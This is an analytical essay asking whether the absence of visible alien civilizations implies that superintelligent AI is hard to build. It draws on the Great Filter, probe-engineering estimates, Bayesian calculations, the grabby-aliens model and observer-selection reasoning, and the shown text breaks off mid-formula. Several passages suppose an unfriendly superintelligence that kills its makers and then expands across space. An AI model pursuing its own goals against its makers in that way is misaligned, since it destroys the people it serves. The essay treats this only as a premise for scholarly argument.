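# Does the empty sky show that superintelligent AI is hard to build?

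## The argument from silence to hard AI

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the number of places in the universe that look fit to produce intelligent life and how little sign of it anyone has found. The Milky Way holds about 250 billion stars and is roughly ten billion years old. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites estimates that three quarters of the galaxy's stars that could host complex life are older than the sun, and that a species with fairly slow starships could settle the whole disk in 50 million to one billion years. By these estimates, a civilization from an older star has had time to reach Earth. Yet astronomers have detected no sign of another technological civilization, on Earth or in the sky. This absence is called Fermi silence, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

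People drew strong conclusions from the silence long before AI entered the debate. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 argument that if old civilizations capable of star travel were common, their absence from Earth needed explaining. Frank Tipler, considering self-reproducing probes, concluded in 1980 that extraterrestrial intelligence probably does not exist.

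A later argument replaces Tipler's probes with AI. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, should be able to cross space more easily than any biological species. If civilizations often built one, we should see some of the results. We see none, so perhaps building one is very hard.

### The Great Filter

The argument borrows its framework from *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the universe: the right star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and an explosion of colonies. Biologists and technologists can tell a plausible story about each step in which it is not especially unlikely. But none of the billion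 trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such a civilization, so at least one of the stories must be wrong. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given lifeless planet will produce a civilization that expands visibly, meaning that it spreads across stars or galaxies and changes them in ways astronomers on Earth could detect.

Humanity's prospects depend on where the filter lies. An early filter lies before our present stage, for instance at the origin of life, and a late filter lies after it. The whole filter must be very strong. Bostrom (2008), in *Where are they?*, compared the situation to many billions of rolls of the dice that all come up empty. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, started from more than 10^20 visible old stars, none of which has given rise to a visible interstellar civilization. The steps from a star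 to such a civilization must therefore cut the odds by a factor of at least 10^20. If only a tenth of those 20-plus powers of ten still lies ahead of us, our own chance of expanding is below one in a hundred.

Hanson put most of the filter in biology, where he thought understanding was poorest. He counted about nine hard steps, which are stages in the evolution of advanced life that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. He added two more requirements, a suitable planet and avoiding self-destruction. Eleven hurdles with an average pass rate of one percent would cut the odds by a factor of 10^22, enough to explain the empty sky.

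### The argument and its authors

Set out in steps, the argument about AI runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence could expand across space, to other stars and probably to other galaxies.
2. It would probably do so, whether or not it shared its makers' goals.
3. Its expansion would be visible from Earth, or would already have reached us.
4. We see no such expansion, and nothing has arrived.
5. So few civilizations, or none, have built a superintelligence near enough and long enough ago for us to notice.

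The second premise separates AI from other catastrophes. A nuclear war or an engineered plague that wipes out a civilization leaves nothing behind that could spread into space. A superintelligence that killed its makers would remain, with goals of its own, and more matter and energy are useful for almost any open-ended goal. An AI that served its makers faithfully would have their reasons to spread: resources, safety and curiosity.

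The researcher Katja Grace made the case in 2010. Suppose an AI built on Earth goes on to reshape much of the reachable universe. Our star will then have passed through the entire filter. Humanity will also have been the first civilization to reach this position in roughly our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, because any predecessor would have rebuilt our surroundings. In that future, the whole filter lies behind us.

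Grace then turned this into a point about probability. The silence shows that the filter as a whole is large. That raises the chance of a large filter at every stage, including the stages still to come, while an AI explosion requires the future part to be tiny. So the silence is evidence against an AI explosion. How much evidence depends on where one started, since a person already convinced that life almost never begins has little left to learn from an empty sky. (Grace thought the effect much stronger under the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence.)

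Gregory Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, argued against a narrower claim, that the sky is empty because of unfriendly AI (UFAI), meaning superintelligence whose goals are bad for human flourishing. Ivliev mentions a proposal of this kind by Michael Garrett, in which rapid AI development stops civilizations before they are stable on several planets. Lewis's objection, which he took from a parenthesis in one of Hanson's blog posts, was that a hostile superintelligence would itself be the expanding, lasting life that nobody sees. He argued that the more confident one is that the filter lies ahead, the less one should think unfriendly AI is the main danger, and that anyone sure it is the main danger should think the filter is mostly behind us. One commenter replied that people at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had never believed otherwise. Lewis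 reposted the essay in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

The reasoning rules out an AI that kills its makers and then expands as an explanation for the empty sky. It does not rule out one that kills them and then stops, or that perishes with them, so Garrett's proposal could still be right in that form. Lewis also conceded that AI might be a grave danger for reasons unrelated to the sky. Intelligent life could be extremely rare and still have, say, only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

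Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, starts from the same opposition. If humanity can face at most one of the two dangers, a late filter or an unfriendly AI, then strong evidence for both must be partly misleading, and evidence for either one is a reason to doubt the other. Miller's models show that people with convincing evidence for both dangers should perhaps be more hopeful than people with convincing evidence for only one.

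Stuart Armstrong gave the shortest version of the argument in 2014. AI, once developed, could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, we might be about to build it, which leaves no room for a filter between us and AI. The filter must therefore be behind us, unless AI is hard to build.

Armstrong concludes that either AI is hard or few civilizations near us reach our stage. AI is hard, in this sense, if almost no civilizations at our stage go on to build superintelligence, and easy if a fair share of them do. The silence and the first three premises count against the combination of easy AI and many nearby civilizations at our stage, but one can reject either part. Concluding that AI is hard therefore requires showing that the early filter is too weak to explain the silence, and nothing in the sky shows that. The online essay *Why I am not too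 worried about AIpocalypse* assumes this step when it claims that, unless humanity is unique, some limit must halt growth before an AI can spread without bound. But whether humanity is unique in this part of the universe depends on the early filter. Someone who thinks the origin of life was a freak event can accept every premise above and still expect superintelligence next year.

Even a sound argument for hard AI would not show that the engineering is difficult, because hard AI is a claim about outcomes, which could have other causes. Civilizations might be able to build superintelligence but destroy themselves just before they do, or agree never to try. A disaster that always strikes just before AI seems a little contrived, because different species would presumably discover dangerous technologies in different orders.

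### Could anything make the trip?

The first premise has the most detailed support. Armstrong and Sandberg asked what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy that a civilization could still reach. They used exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits and what a future civilization could plausibly build. They made two broad assumptions: that people can eventually do on purpose whatever happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform.

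The payload is a machine that copies itself from local materials. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 30 grams for the copier, including its AI. They kept 500 tonnes, the mass of a design Robert Freitas published in 1980, as a cautious upper bound. Their plan dismantles Mercury for power. One square kilometre of solar panels starts the mining, the mined material becomes mirrors in orbit around the sun, and the mirrors power more mining. This growth is exponential and consumes the planet in 31 years. Fixed guns then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for braking.

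| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 t | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The title comes from the fusion case. Each 15-tonne probe needs about 9 × 10^20 joules, so sending two to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If the mirrors turn a third of that into useful power and the guns waste half of it, about 6.3 × 10^25 watts go into the probes, and the launch takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

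The same calculation, run backwards, gives the number of galaxies from which a civilization could have reached us by now. Travelling at half the speed of light, a civilization that set out two billion years ago could have come from any of more than 2.5 million galaxies. At 99 percent of light speed, with a start five billion years ago, it could have come from any of 388 million. An explanation of the silence therefore has to account for millions of galaxies, and the idea that life is common but our own galaxy happens to be empty explains little.

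One objection is that the probes would not survive a crossing between galaxies, which takes millions of years, whereas human spacecraft have flown only for decades. Armstrong and Sandberg named dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. In their formula, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is exp(*dAρ*), where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous particles. For the fastest probes on the longest trips, this is about 31. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion probes per galaxy. The slower probes need fewer than two per galaxy, and ten times the dust would raise that to about a thousand at most. But the formula assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre, which is implausible for a 35-tonne probe. Even if it were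 solid uranium, a probe that thin would be some 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would hit more dust, though it could also carry shielding.

The intergalactic figures are therefore fragile, but the argument can do without them, because the Milky Way alone holds enough stars to make the silence puzzling. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of light speed. It needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, covers a hundred light-years in ten thousand years and could cross the galactic disk in ten million. At that speed, a grain of dust strikes with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the energy it would have at 99 percent of light speed. The drawback is that the trip takes longer, so the machinery has to start up and work after ten thousand years in the cold.

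The silence means that some plausible assumption is false, and the feasibility of interstellar expansion is one of the candidates. Calling expansion "probably feasible" is therefore less reassuring here than in most discussions. Hanson allowed in 1998 that the space between the stars may be much harsher than it looks, even for machines. If it is, Armstrong's either-or omits a third possibility, that superintelligences may be common but unable to leave their home systems.

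A civilization might also be able to spread but not want to. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that staying home takes unanimity. Enthusiasts may want to settle other galaxies, persecuted groups may want to flee there, and a government that wants to stop both has a reason to send its own probes first. This argument works well for a civilization of many factions, but less well for a single AI that has taken control, because it has no factions to restrain and its conduct depends only on its goals. Armstrong and Sandberg also thought that a civilization could colonize the cosmos discreetly with only slightly more effort, which counts against the third premise.

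### Expansion without superintelligence

The argument also assumes that the sky would be empty if hard AI is true and civilizations at our stage are common. That holds only if nobody could expand without a superintelligence, and the engineering studies suggest otherwise. Freitas's 500-tonne probe needed only basic AI. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed the AI in theirs to be programmed cells or modified animal brains. Hanson thought that slow, self-sufficient starships were nearly feasible in 1998 for anyone rich enough. In Ivliev's scenario, the probes need not copy themselves fully. If each successful probe produces two or three more from local material, there are between a million and a billion within a few million years.

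Hard AI therefore explains the silence only with a further assumption. Civilizations may die out in the long interval before they could expand by slower means, or interstellar machinery may be impossible to build without a superintelligence to design it. If an early filter keeps civilizations rare instead, that explains the silence without hard AI. The more likely ordinary civilizations are to spread without superintelligence, the less the silence bears on AI, since common civilizations would then fill the sky whether AI was easy or hard.

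Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, closes this gap with falling birth rates. In Dougan's model, the human population falls to 10,000 around the year 3000 if world fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman. Dougan argues that the same mix of comfort and contraception would empty other inhabited planets. Machines might be expected to carry on alone, but we see none colonizing the galaxy. Dougan infers that machines do not become conscious and remain tools that stop when the last of their makers dies.

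This argument has the same form as the older one but needs more premises. Depopulation has to end practically every civilization, with no subgroup that keeps having children and inherits the planet. Hanson's point about selection counts against that, because the creatures whose purposes lead to the most reproduction end up dominating the future. Dougan also has to assume that consciousness is what makes a machine continue without its makers, and the only support offered for this is the silence itself. A probe with instructions to copy itself can follow them with no inner life, just as crabgrass spreads without one. The inference also still requires other civilizations to have existed. If life almost never starts, there were no machines elsewhere whose failure to become conscious could explain the silence.

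## How far silence shifts the odds: rare life or hard AI

Any explanation of the silence has to make expansion rare. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated how rare by extending Hart's and Tipler's reasoning from our galaxy to the whole universe. In this model, a galaxy starts out untouched and is permanently overrun if a civilization inside it launches a wave of self-copying machines or a wave arrives from another galaxy. Each wave spreads as a sphere growing at constant speed. Kipping assumes that the places the machines take over stop producing observers like us, but assumes nothing about how the machines look from afar.

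The basic formula is short:

f = 1 − exp(−X)

Here f is the share of galaxies overrun by now, and X is the expected number of expansions that would have reached a given galaxy, including any that began inside it. If expansions start independently and at random, the chance that none has arrived is exp(−X). When X is about 0.7, half of all galaxies are overrun. Ten times as many expansions would raise X to about 7 and the share overrun to 99.9 percent.

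Three parameters determine X: how often expansions start in a galaxy, how fast they travel, and how early in cosmic history the first one could start. Kipping used two dates for the earliest start. The cautious one, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, is Earth's age added to the date when the oldest known rocky planets formed. For the other, 4.5 billion years, Kipping assumed that rocky planets could form almost from the beginning.

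| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Expansions that fill half the universe | Per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 24 quadrillion |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies | 1 in 100 quintillion |

A half-full universe is compatible with our existence because we could live in the empty half. Beyond the thresholds, an untouched galaxy becomes unusual.

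The empty sky limits the product of many factors: the share of stars with a suitable planet, the chances that life begins there and reaches our stage, and the chances that such a civilization builds something able to expand and then lets it go. Kipping's model can't identify which factor is small, but it does show how small a factor must be to explain the silence alone. Suppose that every galaxy has produced a thousand civilizations at our stage. A million galaxies then hold a billion of them, and at a tenth of light speed roughly one expansion among that billion is enough to fill half of space. If 99.9 percent of those civilizations failed to build superintelligence, a million would still succeed. So if civilizations are this common, hard AI can explain the silence alone only if far more than 99.9 percent of them fail.

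### The size of the shift

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should move someone between easy and hard AI. Let r be the prior probability that civilizations at our stage are too rare for any to be near us, where "near" means close enough, and early enough, for an expansion to have shown itself by now. If they are that rare, the sky is silent whatever the truth about AI. If they are common, let q be the chance of silence when AI is easy and h the chance of silence when AI is hard. Assume too that the rarity of civilizations has no bearing on the difficulty of AI. Then:

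P(silence, given easy AI) = r + (1 − r)q

P(silence, given hard AI) = r + (1 − r)h

The Bayes factor is the first divided by the second:

K = [r + (1 − r)q] / [r + (1 − r)h]

Multiplying the prior odds of easy against hard AI by K gives the odds after taking the silence into account.

The values most favourable to the argument are q = 0 and h = 1. They mean that if civilizations were common, easy AI would certainly have filled the sky and hard AI would certainly have left it empty. The formula then reduces to K = r. Someone who starts with even odds and thinks civilizations are probably rare (r = 0.9) ends with a 47 percent probability for easy AI, which is hardly a change. With r = 0.5 the result is 33 percent, and with r = 0.1 it is 9 percent. These are the largest shifts the silence can produce for each r, since no choice of q and h brings K below r. They also quantify Armstrong's either-or,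 since the silence lowers the probability of easy AI more when common civilizations seemed more likely beforehand.

Less extreme values weaken the effect. If ordinary civilizations often spread without superintelligence, h falls. With r = 0.5, q = 0 and h = 0.5, the probability that AI is easy ends at 40 percent instead of 33. If q and h are both 0.2, K is 1 for every value of r. The silence would then be strong evidence that civilizations are rare but no evidence about whether AI is hard to build.

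### What the prior for rarity should be

Much therefore depends on r, and the main source of uncertainty about r is the origin of life. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examined this uncertainty through the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilization. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor, and the paper uses a toy example to show how badly this can mislead. The example has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations. The chance of finding it empty is then about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21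 percent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product very small.

Sandberg and colleagues then repeated the exercise with real estimates, drawing each factor at random from values that other researchers had published. In 30 percent of the draws the expected number of civilizations in our galaxy was below one, and in 10 percent it was low enough to leave us alone in the observable universe. In a separate calculation they used their own ranges, and the two figures rose to 52 and 38 percent. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the origin of life. Nobody knows how much of a young planet could have hosted the necessary chemistry, or how large a molecule had to assemble by chance before evolution could take over. The waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so even modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate extremely uncertain. They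 gave the rate a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

Their 38 percent is a little too high for r because some of it comes from civilizations that arise and soon disappear, which is a late filter. When they set every factor except the origin of life to its most optimistic published value, the figure fell to 32 percent. With r = 0.32, a person who starts at even odds and accepts q = 0 and h = 1 ends with a 24 percent probability of easy AI.

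The result depends on how wide the curve is. Suppose each star has one suitable planet and that life, once begun, always reaches our stage. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude then gives a 37 percent probability that civilizations are rarer than one per 100 quadrillion stars, Kipping's middle threshold. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, which still expresses deep uncertainty, the probability is below 5 percent, and even odds on easy AI would fall to about 4 percent. So the argument for hard AI is much stronger for someone who thinks chemists roughly understand how life begins. Life's early appearance on Earth is weaker evidence about how easily life begins than it may seem, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where life failed to appear.

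Sandberg and colleagues then updated their estimates on the silence itself. Finding no civilization in a survey of a thousand nearby stars barely changes the estimates, but the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 to 99.6 percent, and in the observable universe from 38 to 85 percent. These higher figures cannot be used as r, because that would count the silence twice. Nearly all of the change is in the estimate for the origin of life, because evidence that a product is small mostly lowers its most uncertain factor. They concluded that the improbable step probably lies in our past.

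That conclusion depends partly on the ranges they chose for the future. They assume that the share of intelligent species that become detectable is between one in a hundred and one, which leaves almost no room for AI to be very hard to build. They acknowledge that radical uncertainty about this share could overturn the result, as could narrowing the uncertainty about the past to less than seven orders of magnitude. A reader who thinks that as few as one in a trillion intelligent species might build superintelligence has to attribute more of the silence to hard AI than they did.

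The timing of human evolution offers a separate argument that intelligent life is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter noted in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the sun's life, although nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to have appeared when the Earth was younger. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

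In Carter's model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows as t^n. With five hard steps, two thirds of the planets that succeed do so in the last fifth of their habitable period. Earth fits this pattern fairly well, because later estimates give its biosphere only another one to two billion years. But we can infer little from this timing about how rare success is, because the pattern among successful planets is the same whether one planet in a thousand succeeds or one in 10^20.

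In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. The main reason to think each one improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but earlier or parallel cases may have died out without trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestor of the chloroplast only once, more than a billion years ago. They then recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired a similar structure about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody today could tell. A successful innovation can also prevent itself from happening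 again. The first organisms to fill a niche keep newcomers out, and the oxygen that early microbes released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Humans may also have appeared late for an ordinary reason. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Humans could have been likely to evolve, but only once there was enough oxygen.

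Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires planets to acquire oxygen routinely, and if Earth did so by luck, the hard step is geological. Their work removes a reason for setting r high but gives no strong reason for setting it low. Kipping's thresholds do not change, because his model leaves out the course of evolution. Telescopes may eventually provide stronger evidence. If many rocky planets turn out to have traces of life in their atmospheres, the difficulty of life's origin can no longer explain the silence.

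Radio silence barely shifts the odds. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models planets that move at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which they send out signals. It then estimates the chance that Earth would have received a signal from within 500 light-years during its own 65-year Space Age. Across 100,000 random settings, with habitable planets around 60 percent of stars, the median chance was below 42 percent. It fell below 6 percent when the settings were restricted to planets that take about as long as Earth to reach the Space Age. This low chance of receiving a signal means that q and h are both high for radio searches, which puts K close to 1. The modelled civilizations stay at home and transmit for an average of at most 10,000 years, so the result doesn't cover expansion, and any evidence the silence provides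 against easy AI comes from the absence of expansion.

### What AI development adds

The even odds were assumed for convenience, but people can also study the difficulty of AI directly. Our own case is more informative about AI than about the origin of life, because our existence guarantees that life began on Earth, however unlikely that was, but not that attempts to build superintelligence succeed. Progress towards superintelligence is therefore evidence about whether civilizations at our stage can build it.

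Recent AI progress has been fast and is speeding up. The evaluation organization METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI developer Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that the combined test score of Anthropic's internal models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup.

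Largely because of that estimate, the forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of an AI able to replace the best researchers arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent.

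A broader panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. They forecast when most of the panel would agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters said 2047. The panel answered months before METR's report, and part of its outlook was already becoming outdated. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, and METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

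The disagreement hardly matters for this argument, because on a scale of billions of years, building superintelligence in 2027 is no different from building it in 2050 or 2500. Hard AI would mean that almost all civilizations at our stage never build superintelligence. That could still happen if there is an obstacle between expert-level AI and superintelligence, or if civilizations destroy themselves or enforce a permanent ban. But any such obstacle would now have to stop nearly all of them in the short stretch of development that remains, so a prior of 95 percent for easy AI seems reasonable.

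| Prior for rare civilizations (r) | Easy AI after silence, from 50% | Easy AI after silence, from 95% | Rare civilizations after silence, with easy AI at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 66% | 69% |

The table keeps q = 0 and h = 1, the values that count most against easy AI. With r = 0.5, the silence lowers the probability of easy AI only from 95 to about 90 percent, while the probability of an early filter strong enough to empty our surroundings rises from 50 to about 95 percent. Someone who takes the panel's 80 percent as the prior ends at 67 percent for easy AI and 83 percent for the early filter. For someone confident in easy AI, the silence is therefore mainly evidence about biology. It seriously lowers a high prior for easy AI only if that person also firmly believes that civilizations are common, as in the bottom row.

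None of this evidence concerns space travel. METR's tests consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and the panel's definition excludes physical work. Engineers have made some progress on self-copying machines. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes the engineer Alex Ellery, who reported in 2022 that his group had 3D-printed electric motors and judged full self-replication feasible. That is still far from a factory that can rebuild itself from asteroid rock, and no current result shows that a superintelligence would manage to build one or want to.

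The value of q, the chance that common civilizations with easy AI would leave the sky silent, should account for that gap. If q is 20 percent, and r = 0.5, h = 1 and the 95 percent prior stay the same, then given the silence there is an 81 percent probability that civilizations are rare, a 15 percent probability that they are common and their superintelligences have gone unnoticed, and a 4 percent probability that they are common and AI is hard.

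## What observers can expect to see: selection effects and grabby aliens

The value of q, the chance of silence when civilizations are common and AI is easy, depends partly on where observers can exist. Suppose that an expanding civilization takes over every planet it reaches, so that no new civilization can arise there. Everyone at our stage then lives somewhere that expansion has not reached, even if it has reached most of the universe. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions.

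The absence of aliens from Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. But an observer in a region that aliens haven't reached might still see them expanding elsewhere, and the chance of that depends mostly on how fast they expand.

### How much warning the sky gives

Imagine space that does not stretch, and a civilization at distance D that starts to expand at speed v. Its light takes D/c to reach us, where c is the speed of light, and its front takes D/v. The warning time is the difference:

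D(1/v − 1/c)

An expansion front that starts a billion light-years away and moves at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after the light from its start. That warning time falls to 111 million years at 0.9c and about 10 million years at 0.99c.

The same reasoning gives the share of visible expansions that have not yet reached us. Of all the places where an expansion could have started a time T ago, we can see those within a distance cT, and the front has already arrived from those within vT. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share still to arrive is 1 − (v/c)³, which is 88 percent at half the speed of light and 27 percent at 0.9c. T cancels out, so the share is the same for every starting date. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, obtained the same factor for our expanding universe by measuring distances in coordinates that stretch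 with it.

When expanders have filled half the universe, an observer in the empty half should expect to see about five expansions if they move at half the speed of light. The chance of seeing none is below one percent. At 0.9c, the expected number falls to about 0.25, and the chance of seeing none rises to 77 percent. Fast expanders could therefore occupy half the universe while most observers outside their territory saw none of them.

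### The grabby-aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model based on this effect. A grabby civilization expands fast, lasts a long time, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents others from arising there. The model does not explicitly include AI, but a superintelligence that behaved this way would count as grabby.

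The grabby aliens model tries to explain why humanity appeared so early. Carter's power law for hard steps, t^n, greatly favours long-lived planets. About 95 percent of stars outlive the sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets can host advanced life, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. With six hard steps and planets that stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity would be among the earliest one percent. Grabby civilizations would explain this early arrival because they would occupy planets that might otherwise produce observers a trillion years from now, before they can do so.

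| Parameter | Evidence used to fit it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | Timing of life on Earth | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate at which grabby civilizations appear | Humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Within a factor of about two |
| Speed of expansion | No altered regions in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

Two intervals in Earth's history give estimates of the number of hard steps. If e hard steps fit into a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, the average gap between them, and the average time left over at the end, is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen steps. Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues used six in their model as a cautious middle value, after considering why the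 power for a whole galaxy might differ from that for one planet.

They estimated the rate by treating our date as a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin. Humanity may never become one, but they argue that the date is still informative, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping. The speed estimate follows from the geometry above. Regions held by slow expanders would usually look far larger than the full moon, and we see none, which is strong evidence against speeds below a third of the speed of light.

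The simulation scatters possible starting points through space, assigns them dates that follow the power law, and deletes any that fall inside territory another civilization already holds. In the results, grabby civilizations hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume today, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they should meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

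So the sky could look empty to us even if superintelligent AI is easy to build. If most civilizations at our stage build a superintelligence that expands at 0.9c, large parts of the universe may already be full, and we would probably not know. But the model does not show that this has happened. The jumping analogy works only if civilizations like ours have some real chance of expanding. If AI is so hard to build that none of them expand, we cannot use our date to estimate when grabby civilizations appear, and the estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the universe is occupied has no basis.

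The model also needs an early filter. It implies about one grabby civilization per million galaxies, or one per 100 trillion stars at the paper's average of 100 million stars per galaxy. If half of all civilizations at our stage become grabby, only two per million galaxies reach our stage, and nearly all of the filter lies behind us. If a thousand reached it in every galaxy and AI were just as easy to build, expansion would have filled space long before humans could evolve. The selection effect explains why observers in unfilled space see no other civilizations, but it cannot explain why any space remains unfilled 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

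This also limits how many quiet civilizations, those that never become grabby, there can be. With six hard steps and expansion near the speed of light, we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. To expect one to be active in the galaxy now, if each lasts a million years, the ratio must exceed ten million. If expansion is at half the speed of light, the first ratio falls by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of four. So if half of civilizations at our stage become grabby, the expected number of others that have ever lived in our galaxy is between about 1/5,000 and 1/600. Finding the ruins of even one would be strong evidence that civilizations seldom expand visibly, whether because AI is hard to build, because it stays quiet, or for some other reason.

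Much of the case for the model depends on the disputed hard steps. If there were none, as Mills and colleagues argue is possible, humans no longer look early and the main reason to believe in a deadline disappears. A strict limit on how long planets stay habitable would also make humans look less early, though with six steps humanity would still be in about the earliest tenth even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years. The number of steps also affects the forecasts, since fewer steps spread out the starting dates, leave each civilization more galaxies and delay contact. The warning times and the cube formula don't depend on the number of steps.

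### Counting observers

The selection effect also raises the question of whether our existence is evidence that civilizations are common. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA) it is, because a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our situation it predicts. Xu illustrates this with a thought experiment in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. Someone who wakes in a room should, under SIA, think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. If they then learn that their room is among the first ten, the odds return to even, because both outcomes put ten people in those rooms.

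Suppose that worlds where life is common hold M times as many civilizations at our stage as worlds where it is rare. SIA then gives the common worlds M times the weight:

K = [r + (1 − r)Mq] / [r + (1 − r)Mh]

When M is very large, the terms without M become negligible and K approaches q/h. The prior for rare life then has almost no effect on K, which removes the main defence of easy AI. With r = 0.5, q = 0, h = 1 and M = 1 million, K is about one in a million, and a 95 percent probability of easy AI falls to about one in 50,000. This is Grace's result that SIA strongly disfavours an AI explosion. Xu quotes Grace as saying that someone who begins with a one in a billion probability that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects almost none of it there, can end up fairly confident that the future filter is large.

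The result is much weaker if q is above zero. Since SIA counts only observers in untouched space, q should be the share of them who still see an empty sky. Olson found that if we start with almost no idea how often expansions begin, SIA gives a 1 − (v/c)³ chance that at least one is visible. If they expand at 0.9c, the chance of an empty sky is 73 percent. If q is 0.73 and h is 1, K is at least 0.73, and a starting probability of 95 percent for easy AI stays at or above 93 percent.

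This rescue is too generous, however, because it gives easy and hard AI the same M. When AI is easy, more civilizations also mean more expansion, which leaves less room for newcomers. The number of civilizations now at our stage in untouched space is proportional to

a × exp(−apk)

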